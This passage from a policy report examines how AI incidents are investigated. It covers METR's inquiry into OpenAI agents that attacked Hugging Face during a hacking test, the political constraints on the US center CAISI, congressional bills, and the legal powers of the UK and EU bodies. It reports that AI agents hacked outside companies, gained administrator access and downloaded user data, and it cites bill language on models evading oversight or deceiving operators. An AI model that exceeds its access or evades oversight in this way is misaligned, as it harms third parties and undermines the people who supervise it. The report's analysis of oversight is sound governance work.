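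In a joint letter on 8 October, the three dismissed researchers denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

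The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has given few details, which could be because it has a weak case or because employers rarely discuss such matters. The researchers have an obvious interest in having their version believed. Korbak may have broken a rule about confidential material while doing the job in good faith, especially if the rules for talking to METR were vague.

The damage to future inquiries doesn't depend much on whether Korbak is right about why he was dismissed. An OpenAI engineer who gets a call from an outside investigator now knows that the company dismissed Korbak and that he blames his contact with METR. The safe response is to say little and refer the caller to a lawyer. METR can't change this, because it can't compel anyone to talk or protect anyone who does.

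Written rules would reduce the problem. Anthropic's agreement permits employees to share confidential information with METR, and staff can cite a written permission like that, with clear limits, if a manager later objects. The protection would be stronger if the company also promised not to punish anyone for what they told the investigator, and stronger still if a law required it.

### Whether a government institute would have done better

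AISI would have had some advantages in investigating the Hugging Face case. It had tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, so its investigators could have asked OpenAI straight away what the company had done about the security alert from those tests. AISI also has its own funding and computing resources, so it would have depended less on free credits. It would still have needed OpenAI's permission to send confidential transcripts to any other system.

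A government institute could also have spent longer on the investigation. AISI's researchers spent part of the autumn on a single attack, while METR's team had six days with 1,300 transcripts. Both of METR's main datasets came from OpenAI. A government institute might have found it easier to get Hugging Face's logs as well, since Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI and may have preferred to share such records with a public authority.

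On the other hand, an institute's knowledge of released models would have been less helpful than one might expect, because most of the attackers ran on an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Like METR, an institute would probably have been studying this model for the first time, and OpenAI had restricted access to it.

METR was also better placed to work quickly and publish its findings. It started within eight days of the disclosure and published within five weeks, even though the company was still investigating. CAISI could hardly have matched that without the freedom to publish. AISI might have been fast enough, but it would have had to judge OpenAI for running dangerous tests with inadequate isolation just after doing something similar itself. It might have been lenient, or harsh to draw attention away from its own mistakes, and outsiders could not easily have told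 which.

OpenAI's staff might also have been more guarded with a government body. Engineers who knew the FBI had received a complaint about the same events would have had good reason to be careful with anyone from the government. METR's investigators come from the same small research community as the people they interviewed. Gyges treats this as a conflict of interest, and it is one, but it probably also made the conversations easier.

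A government institute would have faced the same main limit as METR, because neither AISI nor CAISI can compel a company to answer questions. Either would have had to negotiate the scope of its investigation with OpenAI, as METR did, while also needing access to OpenAI's next model. An institute might have bargained harder, since refusing a government is more embarrassing than refusing a nonprofit. But OpenAI could still have refused to let it ask why the on-call staff allowed the test to continue on 27 June, and no outside investigator has published an answer to that question.

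## The US center's political position and the bills to give it powers

In 2026 the Trump administration replaced CAISI's new director within days, stopped the center from publishing model assessments, and made major decisions about new models with little input from it. A center under that much political control would find it hard to investigate an incident independently. Several bills in Congress would give CAISI or its department more power over developers, but they would do much less to protect the center from political interference.

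### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, and that people attributed the move partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. But the department said Burns was still onboarding when it selected somebody else, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

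Accounts disagree about whether Burns had properly started, but the administration changed its mind before Burns had done much, so poor performance is unlikely to be the reason. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that many people blamed hostility to Burns's former employer. The letter reports opinion, which the department does not seem to have confirmed.

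The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit. A Commerce spokesperson praised Fall's "scientific leadership", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. But Fall resigned in July, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called abrupt, and in November NIST's director was still running both NIST and CAISI.

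In an investigation, the head of CAISI would have to approve the findings and defend them against an angry company or official, which is hard for somebody with another full-time job. Investigators who used to work at Anthropic might also hesitate to clear the company of fault if they believed Burns had lost the post because of a connection to it.

### A small part in the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

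The Commerce Department blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026 by imposing export controls. CAISI is part of that department and seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline. Officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and former AI adviser David Sacks.

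Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI was also peripheral to the decisions to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then to approve it.

A small role in such decisions isn't necessarily a fault. AISI doesn't decide which models a company may release either, and there are good reasons for elected leaders to make the final choice about export controls. But CAISI's evidence stayed private, so nobody outside the government can tell whether its tests supported the controls or whether officials read the results. An incident investigator can tolerate having its recommendations ignored if the public can read them, but CAISI can't count on publication.

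### The halt on publishing

The administration has not publicly explained why it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. Protecting American companies' secrets might justify some of the halt, but it would be a poor reason to withhold information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The halt seems to have covered that information too, since Khanna asked Lutnick in a letter of 13 August why CAISI had stopped publishing it.

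The center was still not publishing its research in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The White House didn't respond to the AP's specific questions about the center, but gave a general statement promising continued American leadership and pointing to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from a council of science advisers.

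CAISI still publishes guidance under its new name, CAISSI. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system helps people do something they couldn't do as well without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the consultation, which runs until 22 February. The administration seems willing to let the center explain how to test models in general, while withholding what it found in particular ones. An incident report would fall into the second category, because it would be about a particular company's model.

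### Funding and staff

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026. A $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, adds about $5 million a year for two years. AISI has about $88 million a year, according to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), an article by two researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. That is almost six times CAISI's funding with the loan and almost nine times its funding without it.

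A single investigation could use a noticeable share of CAISI's budget. For example, the free credits that METR used at OpenAI were worth about 4% of CAISI's annual appropriation, and they did not cover any replay experiments on the main model.

CAISI's team is small, but Transformer described the team's technical talent as some of the best in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led research on aligning models at OpenAI.

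### Closer to the White House

CAISI officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the arrangement is informal, so outsiders can't check its terms. Critics fear the White House could alter or tone down the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

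The White House's influence over developers could help or hinder CAISI's investigations. The White House can influence developers without a law. Its September request to OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, put AISI's access to new models in doubt. The same influence might get CAISI's investigators into a company within a day, but the White House could also stop their investigation or tell them which companies to investigate.

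CAISI's formal role in the administration's plans is unclear. The framework for overseeing AI models under June's Executive Order 14409 did not cover models that companies use only internally, and the CNAS article urged the White House to add them. The omission matters for incidents because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI never intended to release.

In August, the administration completed a framework for testing new models. Before releasing a model, companies can choose to let the government review its hacking abilities for up to 30 days. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported that officials had briefed the main companies on the details but did not plan to publish them. Transformer had heard in July that CAISI would play a "crucial" part in the White House's voluntary standards. If it does, the public can't see what CAISI must check, so it can't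 judge later whether CAISI missed something.

The administration hasn't announced an investigative role for CAISI under the September accord. Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November the administration hadn't said how it would check that they were keeping their promises.

### What the bills would allow after an incident

Lawmakers have proposed several ways to give the government more information about AI incidents. The table compares four proposals from the summer of 2026.

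| Proposal | Who would get incident reports | Powers after an incident | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | The Secretary of Commerce, within seven days | Subpoenas and investigations to check compliance, with penalties of up to $2 million | Introduced in June |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Nobody | No new ones; it puts CAISI into law | Approved by a House committee in June |
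| Great American AI Act | CAISI's director | The director can ask for an extra audit | Discussion draft, never introduced as a whole |
| FRONTIER Act | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model if catastrophe is imminent | Introduced in July |

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Starks (2026) reported in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*. All four proposals have had support from both parties, so the new Congress could still take up the same ideas.

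### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026), a U.S. House bill, is the only one of the four bills that grants subpoena power. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it, and two Democrats joined him in August, according to PRIA's page tracking the bill. The bill doesn't mention CAISI. It gives every power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could presumably assign the work to the center.

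The secretary would have 180 days to decide which models and developers are dangerous enough for the law to cover. A covered developer would then have to report an event within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it had happened. Reportable events include a model evading human oversight, deceiving its operators or getting into systems without permission. They also include near misses in which only luck or an outsider's conduct prevented a serious risk to public safety or national security. A software maintainer's refusal of malicious code, as in AISI's July incident, might count as such conduct.

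A developer would be exempt from reporting behaviour that came solely from a test designed to produce it, if the model was not in production use and the behaviour didn't indicate what the model would do in production. OpenAI might have tried to use this exemption after the Hugging Face attack, because its agents were taking a hacking test. The argument would have been weak, because nobody had designed the test to make them attack another company.

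The bill might have involved the government earlier. The outage that alerted OpenAI to its agents' administrator access happened on 4 July, according to the Center for AI Safety. If the bill had been law and had covered the model, a report would have been due by 11 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face ended. Commerce officials would still have needed to understand the report and act on it over a weekend, so the report might not have stopped anything. But they would have known about the problem ten days before the public did.

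The limits on the investigative powers matter more for finding causes. The secretary could demand records, compel testimony under oath and conduct investigations, but only to enforce the bill's own requirements. Investigators would therefore examine whether the company reported properly, not why its model misbehaved.

In practice the two overlap, because a report has to include any known or suspected safeguard failure and other information about the cause. An official checking whether the report was complete could therefore ask a lot about causes. To decide when the seven-day period started, the secretary would also need to know what OpenAI's staff understood and when, including the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June. The bill would let a federal official question them under oath.

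The bill would be harder to use for finding out how training had produced the behaviour. A company could argue in court that its training records were irrelevant to whether its report was late or incomplete. The bill also doesn't directly require a developer to preserve the model and its logs after an incident, although the secretary could order the developer to hand over missing records.

The penalties would also make investigations harder. The secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for a violation, and each further day would count as a separate offence. Those sums are small for OpenAI, but its lawyers would still want to sit in on every interview, because the official asking what went wrong could also fine the company for late reporting.

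The bill would reduce that fear somewhat by barring courts and regulators from using a report against the developer that submitted it, except to enforce the reporting rules. They could still act on evidence they found independently. Safety investigators often want similar protection so that a company can describe its own mistake without giving its opponents evidence to use against it.

Publication is the weakest part. The reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The secretary would have to tell certain congressional leaders about them, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or continuing. But the secretary wouldn't have to publish any findings, so another developer with the same flaw in its systems might never hear of the case.

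### Putting CAISI into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act is more modest and has gone further in Congress. It would establish CAISI in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, Roll Call reported.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than a quarter of what AISI has. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer attributed the $20 million figure to a House rule that caps what such a bill can authorise. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported an increase too.

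The bill would give CAISI no new powers to act after an incident. The center would still have no right to enter a company, see a transcript or question anyone. The bill calls for a study of whether the center needs more authority and whether it should leave NIST. At the same meeting, the committee approved another bill that would have NIST set up a voluntary program to track flaws in AI systems. The program could help investigators notice a pattern if companies took part.

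Legal status would make it harder for an administration to abolish the center by order. It would do less to prevent a repeat of what happened in 2026, because an administration could still replace the director, withhold reports and make decisions without consulting the center. Congress could give the director a fixed term, but the Supreme Court ruled in June against protecting agency officials from dismissal. A legal duty to publish incident findings by a set date might be more useful, because Congress and the courts could see when an official had broken it.

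### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Of the proposals, it would give CAISI itself the most to do. Developers of the most advanced models would report "critical safety incidents" to CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The largest of these developers would also have to hire auditors (which the draft calls independent verification organisations) that CAISI's director would license and oversee.

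The auditors would examine each company twice a year, and again whenever the director asked. The director's power to request an audit comes closest to an incident investigation. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the director could send an auditor to assess how the company monitored its agents and managed the risk, and to report back. The auditor could refer violations to the Attorney General, who could seek penalties in court.

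The draft would also protect employees from retaliation if they disclosed violations of federal law or regulations related to AI. This might have reassured OpenAI's staff after the company dismissed METR's contact there. But it wouldn't cover everything an investigator needs to hear, because an engineer who ignores an alert, for example, may have made a serious mistake without breaking any law.

The draft would have overridden many state laws on developing AI models, and a House Democratic commission on AI opposed it within hours. The sponsors then turned the draft's core into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with four colleagues on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

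The new bill shortened the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. A developer would have to report a loss of control over a model even if nobody was harmed. But the reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of CAISI's director. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, so the official could be replaced as quickly and easily as Burns was.

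The FRONTIER Act includes no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents, so the government would learn of an incident quickly but depend on the developer to explain it. The bill also dropped the draft's protections for employees, even though anyone, including an employee, could submit a confidential report.

Its strongest power is for emergencies. If the Secretary of Commerce found in writing that a catastrophe was imminent, the department could suspend a model's development or use, including inside the company, for an initial 45 days. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one event. The Hugging Face attack caused far less harm than that. An investigator would usually want to keep a model available for replay experiments anyway, rather than suspend it.

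Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give emergency powers to a different department, the Department of Homeland Security. It could order a company to act against a dangerous system after consulting the Secretary of Commerce, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). If Congress passed both bills, two departments could order a shutdown but only one would receive the incident reports, and someone would have to decide who preserves the evidence.

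### Investigating an auditor that CAISI had licensed

The licensing plan in the Great American AI Act would give CAISI a new conflict of interest. Suppose an auditor it had licensed approved OpenAI's monitoring in the spring, before the agents attacked Hugging Face in July. To investigate the attack properly, CAISI would have to ask whether the auditor had overlooked a weakness, why CAISI had licensed that auditor, whether anyone on its own staff had read the spring report, and whether the standards were too low.

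CAISI would then be examining its own decisions, as AISI did after its July test. It would be tempted to blame the auditor for breaking the rules, or the company for hiding something, and to leave the licensing standards alone. If only a few auditors had the skills to examine the largest developers, CAISI might also be reluctant to revoke a licence, because the system would depend on those auditors.

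The director's power to request an extra audit doesn't remove this problem. If the company's usual auditor did the work, it would be reviewing its own approval, and the company would normally be its client. A different auditor would help with that but would leave CAISI's part unexamined. The FRONTIER Act would keep the licensed auditors and have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether those auditors remain independent of the AI industry. That is a sensible check on the auditors, but somebody outside the Commerce Department would still need to check the licensing.

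Congress could avoid the conflict fairly simply by giving licensing to CAISI and investigations to another body, or the other way round. CAISI's experience suggests it would be better at judging an auditor's technical methods than at questioning a company's managers, so licensing may suit it more. But it would then have to accept an outsider's criticism of how it used its licensing power.

### The case for expanding CAISI

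The most practical argument for involving CAISI is that incident reports are useless if nobody in government understands them. Under any of the reporting bills, a Commerce official could receive a description of 1,200 agents using a package service as a message board and have a few days to decide how serious it was. CAISI has people who could make that judgement, whereas a new office would have to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic to hire such people.

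The CNAS paper made a similar case after the Hugging Face attack. It listed three think tanks with different politics that all wanted a larger budget for CAISI, of $59 million to $100 million a year. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Support from a company that CAISI tests calls for some caution, but it makes sense because CAISI's staff have found flaws that OpenAI needed to fix.

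More money would also reduce CAISI's dependence on developers. With AISI's resources, it could run thousands of replays on its own computers and assign investigators who hadn't tested the model before release. It could also keep testing new models while some staff spent months on one incident. With $15 million a year, CAISI would probably have to postpone other work to carry out a long investigation.

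CAISI could be useful even if another body led the investigation. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, told the House Oversight Committee on 2 December that companies should have to report serious incidents to the relevant federal regulators and give independent evaluators the access they need (Johnson 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Those regulators would know more about the law than about the models, so CAISI could help them read the transcripts.

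### The case against

The case against the bills starts with the events of 2026. A larger CAISI would be better at finding causes, but the administration could still keep the findings from the public. Subpoena power would add to the concern, because a department under political control could use it against companies the president disliked. Anthropic, in particular, would have reason to wonder whether an investigation was about its model or its relations with the White House, and even a fair report might not persuade people.

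Another objection is that CAISI sits in the Commerce Department, whose main mission is to promote economic growth. Mitchell recalled that when Lutnick renamed the center in 2025, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Some lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State. The Energy Department has national security expertise and supercomputers, but all three departments also answer to the president.

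Some Republicans doubt that new powers are necessary. At the December hearing, Eric Burlison of Missouri asked where existing laws fell short, and warned that a rule that took two or three years to write could be out of date when it took effect. That risk is a fair objection to detailed rules about how to build or test a model, but a weaker one to a power to obtain records after an incident, because investigators will need transcripts and logs however models change.

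Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another nonprofit, argued that the incidents came from human decisions, because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. Chilson wanted agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to use the powers they already have. Chilson is right about the human decisions, and this is a reason not to rely on CAISI alone, because its experience is with models. But the FTC would look for deceptive business practices, and a company can run a dangerous test without deceiving customers.

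Criminal law probably wouldn't cover many of these cases either. The main federal hacking law requires intent to get into a computer without permission, and in many of the incidents nobody had asked the agent to do that. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has suggested making developers criminally liable for hacks by their agents. That might make companies more careful, but it would also give engineers a strong reason not to talk to investigators from CAISI or anywhere else.

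Democrats on the Oversight Committee promised their own investigations from January. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, so one may be the first official body to question OpenAI's managers about the June alert. Committees are less suited to reviewing 1,300 transcripts, and public hearings rarely encourage people to admit mistakes. Lawmakers from both parties have also outlined a SAFE AI Act that would create civil penalties and formal channels between companies, government and outside researchers.

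Other lawmakers, from both parties, proposed a separate cyber and AI review board in November, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A board that didn't test models or license auditors could examine CAISI's work as well as a developer's. Its effectiveness would depend largely on whether Congress gave it subpoena power, which the earlier Cyber Safety Review Board never had, and whether it could publish a report that the White House disliked.

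## The UK institute's lack of legal powers and the powers of the EU AI Office

After an AI incident, AISI has to rely on requests because it has no legal power to make a developer provide anything. The US Congress has considered a bill that includes subpoena power. The European Union has gone further by giving its AI Office the power to demand documents and examine models, and companies that refuse risk large fines. However, those powers are new and were designed for enforcing rules rather than finding the causes of incidents.

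### What AISI cannot require

No act of parliament establishes AISI or sets out its functions, which is why the prime minister could move it to another department in July 2026 without a vote. Some people who want to change this are asking for a statutory footing, which would put the institute's existence and duties in law. Others are asking for statutory powers over companies. Parliament could grant either without the other.

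AISI can't make a developer report an incident. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting.

Another gap on the list was the lack of statutory powers to access models. AISI has no legal means of stopping a company such as OpenAI from deleting the logs of an incident, or of making it share a model's weights. It can't compel an engineer to attend an interview either. The committee and the institute's founding paper both say that AISI isn't a regulator, and no law gives it a regulator's powers to question people.

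Whether AISI can publish its findings is less clear. A government department doesn't need an act of parliament to publish a report, and AISI published findings about its own July incident within a week. But much of what it knows about a model comes from the developer, under agreements whose confidentiality terms are mostly secret. If a company objected to a report, AISI would have no statutory right to override the objection, and it might be sued for breach of confidence and lose future access.

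### British bodies with some of the powers

Several other bodies could compel part of the evidence, each for its own purpose.

| Body | What it can require | Limit in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Documents and interviews, to check compliance with data protection law | The incident must involve personal data that British law covers |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Information and interviews about services under the Online Safety Act | The act covers services that people use, not a company's internal tests |
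| Cyber regulators for sectors such as energy and health | Incident reports from essential services | They usually oversee the victim, not the AI developer |
| Police | Evidence of a suspected crime, with a warrant | It may be impossible to show that anyone intended a crime |
| Commons select committees | Witnesses and documents | They have little hold over people abroad and few staff who could analyse transcripts |

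The ICO is probably the most useful of these. It enforces data protection law and oversees the cyber security of cloud services, online marketplaces and search engines (ICO, *Information Commissioner's Response to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, 2025). It said it was aware of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents and was "monitoring developments closely" (ITPro, *Reports*, August).

In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk. If British users were affected, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) might have grounds to demand records. But it would be investigating whether somebody had failed to protect the data, and would consider why the model attacked a real company only as background.

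The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has at least questioned the developers in public. On 13 October, it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then from AISI, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Such a hearing can put a manager's answers on the record, but an afternoon of questions is not enough to reconstruct a 34-hour attack.

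### The government's position up to the summer of 2026

In July 2025, an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" by the existing regulators, but didn't say yes or no. For example, a hospital that uses AI to read scans would answer to the health regulators, and a bank to the financial ones.

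Ministers repeated this for the next year. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could block a dangerous system before its release, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' transcript of oral evidence, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). The main example Narayan could think of was a 2025 data law's conditions on automated decisions. Narayan said that most other regulators check compliance after release, and that AISI adds an understanding of the models beforehand.

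In March, Narayan named no reporting channel when asked how AISI learns of incidents. In April, Narayan described the institute's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions.

The July incidents exposed a problem with the policy, which focuses on the point of use and so is little help when a model causes trouble before it has customers. The models in those incidents were being tested inside companies or at AISI, so no hospital, bank or sector regulator was involved.

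In the House of Lords on 16 June 2026, a peer pointed out that AISI had found ways round the safeguards on Anthropic's new models and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have the power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister replied that sector regulators were best placed to deal with the risks, and that developers gave AISI early access because they respected it.

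On 8 July, before any of that month's incidents were public, Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In August, Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider compulsory testing if it seemed useful. Both remarks were about testing before release, and Narayan did not promise action on investigations in either.

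### The turn to cyber law

Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that, by September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) gave Parliament the government's fullest account of the summer's incidents on 7 September.

Narayan thought existing security practices and proper monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". The statement also announced £115 million for two programmes, one on biosecurity and one to build a government capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents. AISI was to supply evidence and expertise for possible changes to cyber security rules, and the statement announced no new powers for it.

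An incident response team tries to stop the agents and restore the affected systems, and in its hurry it may wipe a machine that an investigator would have wanted to examine. It isn't clear from the announcement whether the new capability will include people whose job is to find the cause.

On the day of Narayan's statement, speakers at an event in Parliament called for a licensing system for advanced AI and a statutory footing for AISI, according to *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026). A parliamentary committee also called for a dedicated AI bill that month. Labour's election manifesto had promised legislation on the most advanced models, but the consultation was repeatedly delayed.

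The UK government chose an existing bill, the *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025), which updates the security rules for essential services and covers operators whether or not they are established in the UK. It also lets ministers give directions to regulated companies when a threat to their systems endangers national security. Companies would have to notify their regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and send a full report within 72 hours, according to *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*, a summary by the law firm Foot Anstey.

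In February 2026 Ben Spencer, the shadow science minister, moved an amendment that would have made companies state in these reports whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in an autonomous system, even if somebody had prevented the damage (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Eight months later, the government announced that it would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses through the same bill (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

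On 19 October, the UK government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, a purpose very close to that of an incident investigation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith's (2026) opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a new clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refused.

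These would be real powers, and AISI might use them, because it belongs to the Cabinet Office and British officials can normally exercise a minister's powers on the minister's behalf. But much is still undecided. Telecompaper reported that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so nobody could have used the clause to investigate the July attacks.

The bill would also apply to AI developers only indirectly. According to Smith, a developer could come under the rules as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. That might bring in OpenAI as a company, but it is harder to see how the rules would cover an internal research model that no energy company was using, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

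In November the business committee said the UK still lacked compulsory access to models and mandatory incident reporting. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), in Business Quarter, reported that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. This leaves the cyber bill as the only legislation proposed for now.

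### The case for leaving AISI without powers

The main argument for leaving AISI without legal powers is that this arrangement has worked well for testing. Developers would probably share less with AISI if the same staff could later serve them with a legal notice.

Voluntary cooperation also has the advantage of speed. After Mythos 5 attacked a software project during an AISI test, AISI and Anthropic agreed on who could read the transcripts, and both published their analyses within three months. A compulsory request normally has to state its legal basis and give the company time to respond, and the company can challenge it in court. An institute with legal powers could still ask for voluntary cooperation first, but the company's lawyers would know that a compulsory request could follow.

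People could also mistake AISI for a regulator. If it could block a model, companies would present any model it hadn't blocked as officially safe. AISI has avoided giving that kind of approval since its founding, which is sensible because its testers sometimes have only days with a new model.

Smith's objection was about Britain's dependence on foreign companies. Smith cited a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. More powers might add to the delays, but the gap is fairly small given how much more AI law the EU has. The figures also describe releases to customers, and AISI usually gets models earlier.

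Jurisdiction is the harder problem because, as the business committee acknowledged, American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside Britain's legal reach. Google DeepMind would take a British notice seriously because its headquarters are in London, but OpenAI could reply that the logs and the engineers were in San Francisco.

### The case for granting them

Voluntary access is least reliable after a serious accident, when an investigator needs it most. A company preparing a launch wants AISI's testers to find the flaws, but after an accident it has lawyers, insurers and possibly victims to think about, and the questions it would prefer to avoid may be the important ones. OpenAI excluded its staff's earlier decisions from METR's inquiry, and AISI would have had no legal power to make OpenAI include them.

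The voluntary system also depends on which companies join it. In July, Narayan named Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies whose recent models AISI received before release. A month later, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and exploited a flaw in an outside service during a test by the security firm Irregular, eWEEK reported. AISI may have had some contact with Meta, but it had no right to be told about the incident.

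At the October launch of the government's measures, Narayan's advice to developers included "Investigate unexpected behaviour." This is sensible, but the minister has to rely on advice because no law requires developers to investigate.

Britain could also learn from minor incidents before a serious one happens. *AI incident reporting*, a paper by Shaffer Shane for the think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argued for this when AISI was still the AI Safety Institute. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014, and no part of the government had an up-to-date picture of them. Shaffer Shane wanted the science department to build the capacity to "monitor, investigate and respond", and thought the institute should receive the early warnings. Under this plan, AISI would have used the reports without having to enforce rules.

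Much of the public debate overlooks the difference between investigating incidents and stopping launches. The peer in June wanted AISI to be able to stop launches, and a petition, Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*, calls for the same power. An investigator can do without it, but must be able to order a company to keep the model and the logs, hand over copies, and let its staff answer questions. Parliament could grant those powers for serious incidents only and leave ordinary testing voluntary. This would address only part of the worry about trust, because developers would still know that a cooperative test might be followed by an adversarial investigation by the same institute.

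Any such powers should come with more scrutiny of AISI. In September, the business committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. AISI did appear in October, but if it gains the power to demand answers from companies within days, it should respond to Parliament more quickly.

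### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act formally gives most of the powers to the Commission, which exercises them through the AI Office.

| Article | Duty or power | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Developers of the most capable models must track serious incidents and report them, with possible fixes, "without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
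| 91 | The Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance | 2 August 2026 |
| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can request access to it, including its source code | 2 August 2026 |
| 93 | The Commission can request safety measures, or that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 2 August 2026 |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |

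Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendments would mainly delay the deadlines for high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment, and would not change the August 2026 date for these enforcement powers.

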